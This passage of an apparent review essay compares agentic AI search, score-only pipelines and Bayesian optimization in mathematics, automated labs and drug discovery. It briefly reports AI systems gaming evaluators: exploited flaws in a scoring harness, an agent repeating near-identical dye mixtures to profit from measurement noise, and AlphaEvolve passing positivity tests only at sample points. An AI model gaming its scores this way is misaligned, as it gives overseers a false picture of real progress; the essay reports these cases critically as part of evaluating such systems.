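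Farahbakhsh and colleagues corrected the flaws they found and excluded scores obtained by exploiting them. But for ten of their eleven mathematical and systems tasks, they took the rival systems' scores from CORAL's developers, so differences in access to the evaluator could still affect some of those comparisons.

### How much the comparisons prove

Most of AgentDiscover's main results come from one run per system, and a single run can be very misleading. ShinkaEvolve reached 1,156 cycles in its first kernel run and 1,652 in its second, a difference larger than the gap between its first run and AgentDiscover's result. But AgentDiscover won too consistently for luck to be a good explanation. It had the best score of the four systems compared in all five AtCoder contests, which would happen with a probability of (1/4)⁵, or about one in a thousand, if the systems were equally good. Farahbakhsh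 and colleagues also repeated nine tasks two or three times. AgentDiscover had the best average on all nine, and on five of them its worst run beat every other system's best run.

Averages over three runs can also be unstable. EvoTrias averaged 0.733 on signal processing in the main comparison and 0.760 in the governing test, with the same model and number of tasks. That shift of 0.027 is larger than many of the differences between systems in these studies.

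Each of these research groups included its own system in its tests and found it the best overall. This can happen without unfairness, because a team spends months improving its own system on similar tasks and then runs its rivals with roughly their default settings. CORAL's results suggest how much this can matter. Its developers report that one agent beats preset search, but Ai and colleagues, using GLM-5.2, found that CORAL did worse than AdaEvolve. Neither study compared AgentDiscover with EvoTrias, and Farahbakhsh and colleagues did not include AdaEvolve.

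OpenEvolve appears in nearly every comparison, but Gupta and colleagues found it fairly weak when they compared 30 search rules. Their baseline was the simple rule of always modifying the best program so far. They ran it 100 times per problem with each of their two smaller models and 30 times with each of the larger ones. These repeated runs let them check whether another strategy's best result in five runs was better than what the simple rule would reach by luck in five runs. Keeping a larger archive of good programs brought no significant gain, and exploring at random helped in some cases and hurt in others. An agent that beats OpenEvolve may therefore do so partly because OpenEvolve is needlessly complex. Neither Farahbakhsh and colleagues nor Ai and colleagues included the simple rule in their comparisons.

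Some tasks are so easy for current models that the systems score about the same. With Opus 5, all six systems that Ai and colleagues tested reached about 2.636 on circle packing. On seven of the 30 algorithm problems, every system got the same score, either 0 or 100. Easy tasks can also hide the benefits of a better model. In one pair of circle packing runs, Opus 5 began about 10% ahead of GLM-5.2, but the search had closed the gap by the 24th attempt. On signal processing, the two models began almost level and finished 12.6% apart. Researchers who rely on solved problems will therefore tend to conclude that neither the model nor the search method matters much.

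### A comparison that would settle it

The missing experiment would vary governing and proposing separately. Three methods of governing would be enough to start: the simple rule from Gupta and colleagues, a good adaptive program such as AdaEvolve's, and an agent with AgentDiscover's database and fresh starts. Researchers would pair each with two ways of proposing: a single model call and an agent that can run experiments. If the experimenting agent did equally well under all three methods, most of the case for letting agents direct the search would disappear. If self-governing agents increasingly outperformed the others as models improved, that would strongly support the view of Farahbakhsh and colleagues.

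All six combinations would need the same hidden evaluator, and the final programs should be tested on new cases with a formula that scores the right answer highest. Results should be reported against both money spent and evaluations used, because agents use fewer evaluations and pipelines often cost less. The developers of each system could choose its settings in advance, and an independent group could run the tests.

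The number of runs would have to be much larger. To detect a difference d between two averages four times out of five, researchers need roughly this many runs of each system, where σ is the standard deviation between runs:

n ≈ 16σ²/d²

In the governing test on signal processing, the standard deviation between runs (σ) was about 0.047. At that level of variation, three runs are enough to reliably detect only differences of about 0.11 or more, while detecting a difference of 0.03 takes about 40 runs. An EvoTrias run with GLM-5.2 cost $41 on average across the mathematical tasks, so 40 runs of each of the six combinations would cost about $10,000 per task. Even with several tasks and a few models of different strength, the total would be a small fraction of the $6.5 million in tokens that OpenAI's agents used on Navier–Stokes.

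## Results when the test is a slow or costly experiment

A program can score a circle packing in seconds, but testing whether a drug kills tumour cells requires growing the cells and treating them. In the review *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik and four co-authors (2026) argue that this difference affects which AI methods work. In mathematics and program search, checking a candidate costs almost nothing, so a system can afford to produce and score a huge number of them, and this approach has led to better bounds for some decades-old open problems. In biomedicine, each test is slow, costly and only partly informative, so an AI system has to learn from sparse, late and noisy results.

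Suppose one candidate in a hundred works. A score-only pipeline that can check 10,000 candidates will find about 100 that work. A laboratory that can run only 50 tests has a 39% chance of finding even one. If better judgement raised the share of working candidates to one in ten, the laboratory's chance would rise above 99%.

A positive result may also leave a hypothesis in doubt. If a hypothesis has a 10% chance of being true, and the test comes out positive for 80% of true hypotheses and 20% of false ones, one positive result raises the chance to 31%. A second, independent positive result raises it to 64%.

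Costly tests therefore make good choices more valuable, whether a person, an agent or a statistical method makes them. In the research Zitnik's review proposes, "scientists choose which experiments to pursue", while AI continuously checks hypotheses against new results and records the hypothesis behind each result. An AI in this role is closer to a proposal tool with thorough records than to an autonomous discovery agent.

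### Four AI scientists and the people around them

Several AI systems have produced findings that laboratories later confirmed, but Zitnik describes the loop from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis as "still often anecdotal". Four of the best-known systems differ considerably in how they divide the work between AI and people.

| System | Who picks the question | Who picks the next test | Who does the laboratory work | Closest type |
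|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-Scientist | People | People, from the system's hypotheses | People | Proposal tool |
| Robin | People choose the disease | Robin proposes it, and people can intervene | People | Between a proposal tool and an agent |
| Kosmos | People, who also supply the data | Kosmos, using existing data only | Nobody | Agent for data analysis, proposal tool for the laboratory |
| Eve | People set priorities; Eve picks questions about yeast | Eve | Robots | Autonomous laboratory with an agent in charge |

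Google's AI co-scientist, which appeared in Nature in May 2026 as Co-Scientist, leaves most of the decisions to people. According to *Position* (2026), a paper on AI agents in scientific teams, scientists supply the objectives and steer between rounds, while the system's agents generate hypotheses, debate them and improve the winners. Google's researchers reported that existing drugs the system suggested for a type of leukaemia inhibited cancer cells in the laboratory. The system also proposed how certain genetic elements spread between species of bacteria, which bears on antibiotic resistance, and its proposal matched a result that a group at Imperial College London had already obtained but not published. The leukaemia work shows that the system can suggest candidates worth testing. The bacterial work is weaker evidence about autonomy because people had chosen a question they knew had an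 interesting answer.

Robin, from the nonprofit laboratory FutureHouse, does more of the reasoning between experiments. Its developers asked it to find a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin read the literature and proposed helping cells at the back of the eye to clear debris. It then suggested drugs and a way to test them. People ran the tests, Robin analysed the data, and its next round of suggestions included ripasudil, an existing eye drug. Ripasudil helped cultured cells clear more debris, but this does not show that it would improve a patient's sight.

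Kosmos, from the FutureHouse spin-off Edison Scientific, works alone for up to 12 hours on a question and a data set that a person supplies. It writes analysis code, reads papers and produces a report. For the November 2025 paper that introduced Kosmos, independent scientists checked statements from the system's reports and judged 79.4% of them accurate. The figure was 85.5% for statements about data analysis and 82.1% for statements about the literature, but only 57.9% for statements that combined or interpreted findings. If errors were independent, a conclusion that depended on three such interpretations would have all three right only about 19% of the time. Kosmos is therefore least reliable at the kind of reasoning an agent would need to decide what to test next.

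Eve is the only one of the four whose own robots carry out the experiments. Ross King, now a professor at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, developed it for drug discovery, and King's team has since added language models and automated reasoning. Wik (2026), in *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries*, explains that the team gave Eve earlier studies and information about the genome and metabolism of brewer's yeast. Eve then picked promising questions, recommended experiments, evaluated the outcomes and revised its hypotheses. One finding was that the amino acid glutamate strengthened the effect of a compound that slows yeast growth. People still set the research priorities and judged the wider significance of the results. King, the study's senior author, expects such systems to assist scientists rather than replace them for now.

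*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey from August, found only nine systems that complete the whole discovery loop. In seven of them, a program or another mechanical check judges the results. The survey found external validation by physical experiment for just one, CAMEO, a 2020 materials system that predates today's language models. CAMEO makes its choices using Bayesian active learning, a close relative of Bayesian optimization, according to *Towards Agentic Intelligence for Materials Science* (2026). By the August survey's standard, the best evidence for completing the loop in a laboratory came from a statistical method, though Chalmers announced Eve's results a month later.

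### A cheaper recipe for protein

The largest published experiment of this kind tested ways to make proteins outside living cells. In this method, researchers add DNA to lysate, the liquid contents of broken-open bacteria, along with salts, sugars and other reagents. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe how OpenAI's GPT-5 designed mixtures and a robotic laboratory at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks tested them. The laboratory tested 36,000 mixtures in six months. The best one made a standard fluorescent protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the best published recipe's $698, and produced 27% more protein per litre.

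GPT-5 started without any example mixtures. It designed plates of 78 mixtures each, read the results, wrote notebook entries and designed the next round. Before it saw the paper behind the $698 recipe, it had suggested several of the cheaper ingredients that made that recipe possible. It is hard to tell how much these suggestions came from the experiments and how much from its training.

According to the paper, people mostly prepared, loaded and unloaded materials, but they also made several important improvements. When GPT-5 wrote in its notes that repeated measurements varied too much, Ginkgo's staff tested and changed the stock solutions. They also bought new reagents GPT-5 had requested, wrote the robots' protocols, and improved both the lysate and the DNA. Before the fourth of the six rounds, the team gave GPT-5 internet access, data analysis software, more detailed measurements and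 the paper with the $698 recipe. Performance jumped in that round, but because these changes were made together, nobody can tell which mattered most.

The costs are another reason for caution. Lysate and DNA made up more than 90% of the cost of the earlier recipe. Ginkgo's protocol used smaller, fixed amounts of both in every reaction, so GPT-5 couldn't vary them. Based on the paper's figures, the cost of a litre of mixture fell from $1,676 to about $1,283, and roughly five sixths of that saving came from lysate and DNA. GPT-5's mixtures produced more protein from less lysate, but the lysate had also improved. The figures for the earlier recipe come from the paper that reported it, so differences between the two laboratories' materials may also affect the comparison.

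Smith and colleagues compared their results with a published record. That comparison doesn't show what Bayesian optimization would have found with the same robots, improved lysate and 36,000 reactions, which can only be learned by running it. It might have done worse, because it couldn't have introduced new reagents, or it might have reached a similar recipe sooner.

Only two of the 480 plates the robots ran in the six main rounds had fundamental design flaws, partly because software rejected invalid designs beforehand. To allow for rejections, the team asked GPT-5 for twice the number of designs required. One flawed plate exceeded the permitted volume. Béchard reports in *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* that technicians noticed this and ran the plate anyway at the larger volume. In the other, GPT-5 had made a unit conversion error, and every well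 contained only glucose and ribose.

The team also tried to predict which designs would work by having another language model, acting as a principal investigator, score each design in the first three rounds. The best mixtures came from both high-scoring and low-scoring designs. Systems like Co-Scientist, which rank hypotheses before anyone tests them, need evidence that their rankings predict results better than these scores did.

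### The dispute over A-Lab's compounds

A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, makes inorganic materials by mixing and baking powders. Its robots can run all night, and its software interprets the results and proposes the next experiments. Sisson reports that the lab now works about 100 times as fast as a human researcher. A-Lab runs experiments autonomously, but people refine the machines, set the direction and decide what to test next.

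The best-known paper on A-Lab, published in Nature in 2023, claimed that the lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. Outside chemists disputed this, arguing that the automated analysis of X-ray patterns was unreliable and that many of the products were known compounds with a less orderly arrangement of atoms. Nature later published a correction. *Automated Materials Data and Knowledge Extraction using Machine Learning* (2026) gives the count as 36 of 57.

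The new count lowers A-Lab's success rate only modestly, from 71% to 63%. The larger problem was that the laboratory could make powders much faster than it could identify them. If one experiment in ten is wrongly measured as a success, running 100 times as many experiments produces 100 times as many false successes. A-Lab's speed is still useful, but chemists need a better way to identify the products before they need a better way to choose targets.

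### Agents against Bayesian optimization

Bayesian optimization also uses earlier results to choose the next experiment, so comparing it with a language-model agent on the same experiments shows whether the agent adds anything beyond that.

Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025) reported an early, unfavorable result for agents in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*. They used records of experiments in which biologists had switched off more than 18,000 genes one at a time. A language model picked 128 genes in each of five rounds, trying to find those with a large effect. As a control, the researchers shuffled the results before showing them to the model. In one data set, Claude 3.5 Sonnet found an average of 59.4 such genes with the true results and 57.6 with the shuffled ones. The pattern was much the same in the other four data sets. The model evidently chose genes from what it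 already knew and learned little or nothing from the experiments.

That knowledge was still valuable. Random choice would have found about 23 of the genes in the same data set, and a standard Bayesian method found 147.8. But in three of the five data sets, Claude did better than both statistical methods in the study, even with shuffled results. The statistical methods relied on numerical descriptions of genes produced by smaller language models. An agent can therefore beat an adaptive algorithm without adjusting its choices to the results.

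For the same reason, beating random choice is weak evidence that an agent learns from results. *Towards AI Scientists that learn from the lab* (2026), a blog post by the biotechnology company Owkin, reports that agents given experimental results found 166% to 185% more relevant genes than random selection did. In the example above, Claude found about 150% more even though the results it was given were meaningless.

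Newer models do seem to use the results. In *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a robot mixed red, yellow and blue dyes with water to match how a target absorbed light. Claude Opus 5 chose the mixtures in three campaigns and Bayesian optimization chose them in another three, with 48 trials per campaign. The prompt didn't mention dyes, so Claude couldn't simply rely on what it knew about colour. The optimizer began with 12 random mixtures, whereas Claude always began with an equal mixture and the four pure liquids. The table also shows how many more trials each needed after these initial ones.

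| Target | Bayesian optimization: trials to match | After its 12 random trials | Agent: trials to match | After its 5 planned trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 9 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 34 | 22 | 23 | 18 |
| 3 | No match in 48 | – | 11 | 6 |

The agent beat the optimizer on all three targets, and on two of them it finished before the optimizer had made its first informed choice. The agent's lead on the first two targets was 11 trials in total, but only 4 when counting just the trials after the five opening mixtures, and anyone could program Bayesian optimization to start with the same five. The third target is better evidence for the agent. It detected that one measurement was levelling off and switched from fitting straight lines to fitting curves that allowed for this, while the optimizer kept its original type of model and settled on mixtures that were close to the target but not close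 enough.

With only one run per method and target, luck could explain much of the difference. The experiment also shows that agents can try to game a physical evaluator. After matching the target, the agent repeated nearly identical mixtures so that random measurement error might give it a better score. For the third target, it ran simulations to plan these repeats.

Other studies suggest combining the two methods. Cissé, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Can we automate scientific reasoning in closed-loop experiments using large language models?*, found that hybrids of language models and Bayesian optimization did better than Bayesian optimization alone on two benchmarks, light-driven hydrogen production and a simulated ball game. Language models alone did best when they picked one experiment at a time, and sometimes matched or beat the hybrids.

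In *La Agente Óptima*, Möller, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested a hybrid agent, Óptima, on real chemistry. Óptima sets up Bayesian optimization, monitors it and steps in when something goes wrong. They compared it with a human-directed Bayesian optimization campaign on the same reaction and equipment.

| | Óptima | People |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 23 | 50 |
| Best yield | 58.8% | 70.9% |
| Best yield for the same spending on materials | 58.8% | 63.9% |
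| Experiments that produced nothing | 2 | 27 |

The people achieved a higher yield, but Óptima used less than half the starting material and cost 13% less overall, even though it spent more on model use than on chemistry. The yields are not quite comparable, because in its first 20 experiments Óptima was trying to save materials as well as raise the yield. Both campaigns used Bayesian optimization, so the comparison mainly concerns who should set it up and supervise it.

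### When the plan has to change

The case for agents is stronger when the plan turns out to be wrong. In another of Möller and colleagues' experiments, Óptima looked for a mixture of alcohol and detergent that would make droplets meet a surface at an angle of 65 degrees. The program it first used recorded every failed measurement as 180 degrees, the worst possible result. One failure came from a mixture with more alcohol than the equipment could prepare, and the optimizer then avoided high-alcohol mixtures for its next eight suggestions. Two more failures, in a range that looked promising, occurred because a light had shifted slightly.

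Óptima found the mistake when it reviewed the results and proposed treating failed measurements as missing. It kept the 18 valid results and restarted the search. The best angle improved from 71.4 to 67.8 degrees over the whole experiment, and Óptima concluded that these two ingredients probably couldn't reach 65. An ordinary optimizer would have kept using the bad data. But the faulty program was the agent's own, and a person had to work out that the light had moved.

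Agents made a similar correction in a search for aptamers, short strands of DNA that bind to a chosen molecule. *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (2026) reports that tests against several targets showed that some strands bound to almost anything. The agents identified the cause from raw sequencing data and switched to strands with different structures. An optimizer that scored strands only on binding strength would not have penalized them for binding to other molecules. If researchers had anticipated the problem, though, they could have included the other targets in the score.

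Human experts can also change a plan, and in one direct comparison they did better than a language model. In *Large language models do not replace chemists in a closed-loop catalysis experiment*, Yeow, Xiao and colleagues looked for mixtures, drawn from 25 ingredients, that would produce hydrogen using light. According to Möller and colleagues' summary, a team of chemists and a language model each had 160 experiments. The model concentrated on a narrow set of mixtures and made reasoning errors that only human inspection caught. The chemists explored more widely, and their best catalyst was more active on average than the best from either of two model runs.

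### People, instruments and biology

The chemists spent 34.7 person-hours thinking about their 160 experiments, while the model needed about one hour and got through experiments twice as fast. The laboratory could have finished both model runs in roughly the time the chemists took, but the chemists' catalyst would still have been the best of the three. Waiting for an expert was worth it here, though a better model could easily change that.

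In most of the other experiments, decisions took little of the time. Each trial in the dye experiment took about four and a half minutes. The agent spent 19 seconds of that on its decision, compared with 16 for the optimizer, so an instant decision would have made the campaign only about 7% faster. Óptima's chemistry campaign lasted 128 hours, and the equipment was idle for 94 of them, mostly at night and during a 45-hour stop to prepare hardware. The agent worked for just over two hours, so by Amdahl's law a faster agent would have made almost no difference. Running the equipment without a break would have made the campaign nearly four times as fast.

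OpenAI says in its announcement of the protein work, *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), that "in much of life science, the bottleneck is iteration". The project only partly supports this, because robots and preparation limited its speed more than biology or GPT-5 did. Each reaction usually took 20 hours, so waiting for six rounds of reactions would have taken five days. The project took six months because the laboratory had thousands of mixtures to test, shared its machines with other work, and stopped to buy reagents and improve materials.

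How often people have to step in varies widely. The dye robot ran six campaigns of about four hours each, 24 hours in total, without manual correction. At A-Lab, a jammed rack, a spilled sample or an empty container can stop the work until somebody responds to an alert. Óptima's operators sent it 69 messages during its five-day campaign, an average of three for each valid experiment, and a technician had to confirm the vial layout before the chemistry could begin. Work with powders, several instruments or changing goals still needs quite a lot of human help, while simple liquid handling needs very little.

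Autonomy saves the most time when experiments are short and can run around the clock. *Principles and Techniques for Agentic Research in Experimental Physics* (2026) describes an agent that performed 151 experiments in 20.8 hours while setting up a magnetic resonance instrument, or about one every eight minutes. If each had waited another half hour for a person, the work would have taken four days. A Bayesian optimization program would also avoid that wait, if somebody had already written one for the task.

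Robots account for much of the speed that people attribute to AI. PNNL (2026), a US government laboratory, says that automating its battery experiments lets researchers run 5 to 10 times as many as they could by hand. Its AI agent translates the researchers' goals into instructions for the robot, which makes the robot easier to use, but people can still decide what to test.

An agent can't speed up the biology in animal experiments or patient trials. If a tumour takes three months to respond to a drug, it will take that long whether an agent or a person chose it. An agent could still help by avoiding pointless trials. *When Should an AI Scientist Stop?* (2026) argues that language models already suggest more experiments than laboratories can run, and that it is harder to decide which would be informative and when to stop. So far these studies provide little evidence that agents make those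 decisions better than experts do.

### Separating agency from adaptation

A controlled trial could compare four methods using the same robot, targets and number of experiments. The first would be Bayesian optimization with well-planned initial experiments. The second would be Bayesian optimization that an agent sets up and can repair. In the third, an agent would choose every experiment. The fourth would be the same as the third, except that the agent would receive shuffled results, as in the study by Gupta, Hartford and Liu.

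If the agent did equally well with real and shuffled results, its advantage would come from prior knowledge. If it used the real results but did no better than well-planned Bayesian optimization, laboratories could get the same benefit from an ordinary algorithm. If only the method with repairs did better than the others, agents would be useful mainly for supervising experiments. To test this properly, the researchers would need to introduce realistic faults, such as a shifted light or a contaminated reagent, without alerting any of the systems.

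This trial would take about two weeks of continuous running on the dye robot, since testing four methods on 20 targets requires 80 campaigns of four hours each. Model use would cost about $400 at the $7 per campaign that Qin and colleagues paid for Claude. The same design with Óptima's reaction would take 57 days, even with only ten campaigns per method, because each campaign uses the equipment for 34 hours. Another laboratory should then repeat the best results without knowing which method found them.

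Testing how well agents choose questions would need a different trial because, according to *AI & the Discovery of Molecules through Autonomous Laboratories*, many discovery problems "lack the clean success metrics" that helped other areas of AI to advance. Agents, expert teams and experts with a proposal tool could each receive the same amount of laboratory time in the same field. Each group would submit a list of its preferred hypotheses and a list of those it had rejected. An independent laboratory would test a random sample from both lists without knowing where each hypothesis came from. If an agent's rejected hypotheses worked as often as its preferred ones, its choices would be adding nothing, even if it made many discoveries.

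## Scientific domains where score-only pipelines may stay competitive

A score-only pipeline usually produces worse candidates than an agent, but it produces them cheaply. It can stay competitive wherever tests are cheap and reliable enough to sort through many failures. Tests vary enormously between sciences. Running a small program can cost less than a cent, while testing a drug can take years of work.

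### The cost of one success

Let a candidate cost g to generate and e to evaluate, and let it succeed with probability p. If attempts are independent, a failure leaves the search where it started, so the expected number of attempts N satisfies N = 1 + (1 − p)N. This gives N = 1/p, and therefore

expected cost per success = (g + e)/p

An agent is cheaper than a pipeline only if

p(agent) / p(pipeline) > (g(agent) + e) / (g(pipeline) + e)

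Suppose a pipeline's candidate costs $0.10 and an agent's costs $5, because the model reads, plans and runs trials before submitting it. The table shows how much more often the agent must succeed.

| Cost of evaluating one candidate | Required ratio of success rates |
|---|---|
| $0.01 | 45.5 |
| $1 | 5.5 |
| $10 | 1.49 |
| $100 | 1.05 |
| $1,000 | 1.005 |

The agent has to succeed about 46 times as often as the score-only pipeline when each test costs one cent, but only about 0.5% more often when each test costs $1,000 (for example, 10.05% of the time instead of 10%).

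Actual price gaps can be much smaller than fifty to one. In *AgenticEvolve*'s equation-discovery tests, the agent's candidates cost about two cents each and the pipeline's about one, so the agent had to succeed only a little over twice as often. The number of tests an agent can save is also limited, because p cannot exceed 1. If a pipeline already succeeds half the time, even a perfect agent only halves the number of tests.

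### Where the formula needs correcting

Attempts in a real search depend on earlier ones. Pelleriti and colleagues took the prompts that had produced a new best program at 36 points in a pipeline's search and ran each one ten more times. The typical rerun recovered 76% of the original score, almost always with a different program. Much of the gain therefore came from what the prompt already contained, and the chance of success changes during a run and can stop rising. Most attempts in these runs were on branches that contributed nothing to the final program, so doubling a budget may add very little.

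An average success rate can also hide problems that a pipeline can't solve. Suppose it succeeds on 10% of attempts at half of the problems and never on the rest. Its average success rate is 5%, which would imply about 20 attempts per problem, but no number of attempts will solve the second half. If the generator can't express a problem's solution, the success probability p is zero and the cost per success is infinite.

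The formula also assumes a perfect evaluator. *Odds Law* (2026) calculates what happens with an imperfect one, which accepts a share β of correct candidates and a share α of wrong ones. Passing the test multiplies the odds that a candidate is correct by β/α, which is 900 when β = 0.9 and α = 0.001. If one in ten of an agent's candidates is correct, an accepted one is correct 99% of the time, but if one in a thousand of a pipeline's candidates is correct, that figure is only 47%. Generating more candidates doesn't solve this, because false acceptances limit what even a very large budget can achieve, as *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) shows.

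Laboratories often deal with this by screening candidates on a computer and then running a decisive experiment, at a cost c, on those that pass. The expected cost per confirmed success becomes

(g + e)/(pβ) + c × [1 + (1 − p)α/(pβ)]

The first term is the cost of generating and screening candidates until a correct one passes. The second is the cost of the experiments, including those on wrong candidates that pass. Suppose an experiment costs $200, screening costs one cent, and β is 0.9.

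| Wrong candidates that pass the screen | Pipeline: 1 in 1,000 candidates correct | Agent: 1 in 100 candidates correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $2,542 | $977 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $344 | $759 |

With the poor screen, the agent is cheaper than the pipeline even though it succeeds only ten times as often, well below the 46 times that the simple formula requires. The pipeline is cheaper with the better screen, so a laboratory that wants to keep using a simple generator should work on its evaluator first.

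A pipeline's score must be inexpensive to compute, but it must also track the real goal and resist gaming. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* describes AlphaEvolve exploiting tests that checked a condition such as positivity only at sample points. A function can pass such a test and still be negative between the points.

The score also has to give enough information to guide the next attempt. In one problem, researchers wanted to arrange cylinders so that every pair touched. A score based on the distances between cylinders worked better than a count of touching pairs, because it rewarded arrangements that were nearly right. If progress depends on knowing why a candidate failed, somebody has to investigate between attempts, and an agent can do that.

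### Verdicts by domain

These verdicts apply to the typical task in each domain, but a domain can contain several kinds of task. For example, removing noise from measurements of single cells is a biology problem, but a program can score the answer, so it has more in common with program optimization than with drug trials.

| Domain | Best fit | Confidence | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
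| Mathematical constructions | Score-only pipeline for surveying many problems; agentic search with a fixed evaluator for setting records | Moderate | Agents winning at equal cost across a large set of problems |
| Formal proof | Agentic search with a fixed evaluator | High | A score for unfinished proofs that predicts which will succeed |
| Program optimization | Agentic search with a fixed evaluator | Fairly high | Agents losing their lead on new test cases at equal cost |
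| Machine-learning research | Agentic search with a fixed evaluator | Moderate | Agents choosing better research questions than people, which would favour open-ended agents |
| Weather prediction | Score-only methods | High for making forecasts, low for designing new models | Agent-designed models that do better in a later season |
| Protein and binder design | Score-only pipeline | Moderate | Agents finding binders for targets on which pipelines fail |
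| Materials screening | Score-only pipeline | High for properties a program can compute | Demand shifting to properties that only experiments can measure |
| Drug development | Open-ended agent in principle; people with proposal tools for now | Low | Results from clinical trials |

### Mathematical constructions

In many open mathematical problems, the goal is to find an object with an extreme property, such as the largest set that avoids some pattern. A program can check such an object quickly, and the score is the property itself. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. AlphaEvolve matched the best known results on most, improved several, and fell short on some. Preparing a problem took up to a few hours on average, whereas some of AlphaEvolve's users in other fields spent months refining their goals.

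One experiment with the system illustrates the cost formula and its main limitation. The problem was an inequality about how evenly a function's overlap with a copy of itself can be spread out. The researchers compared a strong language model with one that cost about 15 times less per input token and 30 times less per output token. The cheaper model beat the best published bound for a few dollars. It needed about twice as many calls as the strong model, so its model costs per success were roughly 7 to 15 times lower.

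The cheap model failed on a harder problem, which was to construct a Nikodym set with as few points as possible. A Nikodym set must contain, for every point in the space, a line through that point, except perhaps the point itself. The model never found the most elaborate constructions. Its probability p of finding one on a given attempt may have been close to zero, and its low price didn't help.

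AlphaEvolve's search programs, like those it wrote for circle packing, also keep costs down, because one expensive model call can lead to millions of trials that each need little compute. These programs do some of what an agent would do by running its own experiments, but without a model having to read each result.

Even a language model may be unnecessary late in a run. Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of mathematical runs and used Bayesian optimization to tune the numbers in them, with 24 evaluations per program. For 13 of 15 programs, this matched or beat the full run's best score. A laboratory could therefore stop the pipeline once it has a promising program structure and leave the tuning to a cheaper method.

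Agents have since lowered the upper bound for the overlap inequality further. The best bound before AlphaEvolve was about 1.510, and Farahbakhsh and colleagues report that AgentDiscover reached 1.50274 with a $100 budget and web access. CORAL reached 1.50282 with the same budget. An agent is probably the better choice for setting a record, but a pipeline may be more useful for finding out which of 100 inequalities are easy to improve.

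Human advice can also make up for some of what a pipeline lacks. In one version of the Nikodym problem, set in a plane with q² points, AlphaEvolve at first saved only about q log q points. After the researchers told it that a saving of about q^(3/2) was possible, it immediately found constructions with savings of that order. When q is about 10,000, this raises the saving from roughly 100,000 points to a million, ignoring constant factors. The researchers supplied only the size of the saving, which is much less work than directing a search.

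However, a construction often answers only half of a question. A packing of circles in a square proves a lower bound on how much fits, but proving that no packing does better requires a separate argument. For Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction, the researchers passed AlphaEvolve's constructions to Deep Think, a reasoning model that derived formulas and proofs. AlphaProof then formalized one of the simpler proofs in Lean. In four dimensions the proofs were too difficult for AlphaProof, and the researchers checked them by hand.

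Score-only pipelines have plenty of problems to work on. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) collects unsolved problems whose answers a program can check without a formal proof. But such problems are a minority of those mathematicians want to solve. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that only 78 (21%) of the 372 results OpenAI released in October 2026 were counterexamples. Most of the others were general proofs.

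### Formal proof

Formal proof is a difficult domain for a score-only pipeline because the proof checker, though the most reliable evaluator in science, gives the search almost no direction when it checks only complete proofs. Suppose a proof needs 100 steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time. About one attempt in 37,600 will succeed, and the search will take about 3.8 million model calls.

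Now suppose the checker tests each step before the model continues. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) proves that n steps then take n(1 + c)/(1 − ε) units of work on average, where a model call is 1 unit, a check is c units, and each attempt at a step fails with probability ε. In the example, this comes to about 111 model calls and 111 checks. If a person supplies the list of steps, a pipeline could fill them in one at a time. For a famous open problem, though, nobody has the list, and deciding what to prove along the way takes most of the effort.

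The big results of late 2026 came from systems that could do that work. On October 6, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced many results from an internal model, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimization problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximations is as hard as some of the hardest problems in computing. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from one prompt to one agent.

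Leech and colleagues supply figures for a rough cost estimate. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and reported results on 372, so p was about 0.09. Each result took about three hours of computing on average, which Leech and colleagues guess cost between $100 and $1,000. If failed attempts cost the same as successful ones, each reported result cost roughly $1,100 to $11,000. OpenAI said the model had fully solved 63% of the 372 problems, so each full solution cost roughly $1,700 to $17,000. Even the upper figure is low for a research result, so an agent doesn't need a high success rate to be worth using.

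Leech and colleagues write that 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof, and that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Even with a proof checker, then, a result can score well without solving the original problem.

The Unique Games proof did have a Lean certificate. The day after the release, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that humans had apparently understood almost none of the new proofs. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, found much of the text unclear but said that the proof introduced a completely new construction. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* suggests that AlphaEvolve would be the wrong tool for problems that need new ideas of this kind. The paper recommends the system for results that somebody could reach by combining known ideas, given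 enough time.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis involved more human direction. This 1859 conjecture states that the important zeros of a certain function all lie on one line, which determines how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Alpöge released the proof, written with Claude, on November 20. In the announcement, which Borretti (2026) quotes in *Re: Riemann*, Alpöge says he had the idea of combining two methods from a simpler setting and guided Claude to a similar situation in the real problem. From there, he says, Claude "far outpaced" him.

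*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a Quanta Magazine article that contrasts Alpöge's months of guided work with OpenAI's single prompts. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, a number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026) says it is unclear how much of Alpöge's success reflects skill with AI and how much reflects better models and more computing. Either way, the proof is evidence for a guided model with a fixed judge, but it provides little evidence about agents that choose their own questions.

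Alpöge's proof was too long to referee in the usual way, with 17 million lines of Lean and written versions of more than 250,000 pages. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. The checking was unusually thorough. Experts had already vetted the formal statement in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement, and several checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof.

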